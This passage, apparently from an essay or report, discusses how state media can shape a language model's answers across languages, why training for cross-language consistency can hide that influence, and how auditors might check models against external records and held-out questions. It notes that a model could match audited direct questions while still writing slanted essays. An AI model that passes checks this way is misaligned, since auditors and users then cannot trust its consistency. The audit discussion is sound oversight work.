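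Stating rival claims makes answers longer, and someone has to decide which claims are serious. A state can lay claim to almost anything, so if a model mentioned every official claim, a government could get its position into answers in all languages by announcing it.

### How identical answers can hide an influence

Suppose a model's answers about a government score 80 out of 100 for favourability in that country's language and 40 in English. A developer who trains the model to give the same answer in both languages might end up with 60 in each. An audit that compares languages would find no difference. But the state's text would still affect the model, and it would now make the English answers more favourable than before.

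Removing the gap would also remove a useful warning. Researchers noticed the influence of state media partly because the Chinese and English answers differed. A bilingual reader can notice the same difference and may then check other sources.

Training a model to answer consistently across languages might not affect the tasks where the influence matters. A developer would probably train it on direct questions such as "Is China an autocracy?", because their answers are easy to compare. The model could learn to give matching answers to these questions and still write a slanted essay in Chinese.

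Auditors can guard against this by checking answers against a source other than the model's answers in another language. For casualties, they could use an event record, and for territories, a list of who governs and who claims each place. No such record exists for political judgements, so auditors would need to examine the training text, which the companies that own the most widely used models mostly keep secret. Auditors can also withhold some questions and writing tasks from the people who train the model.
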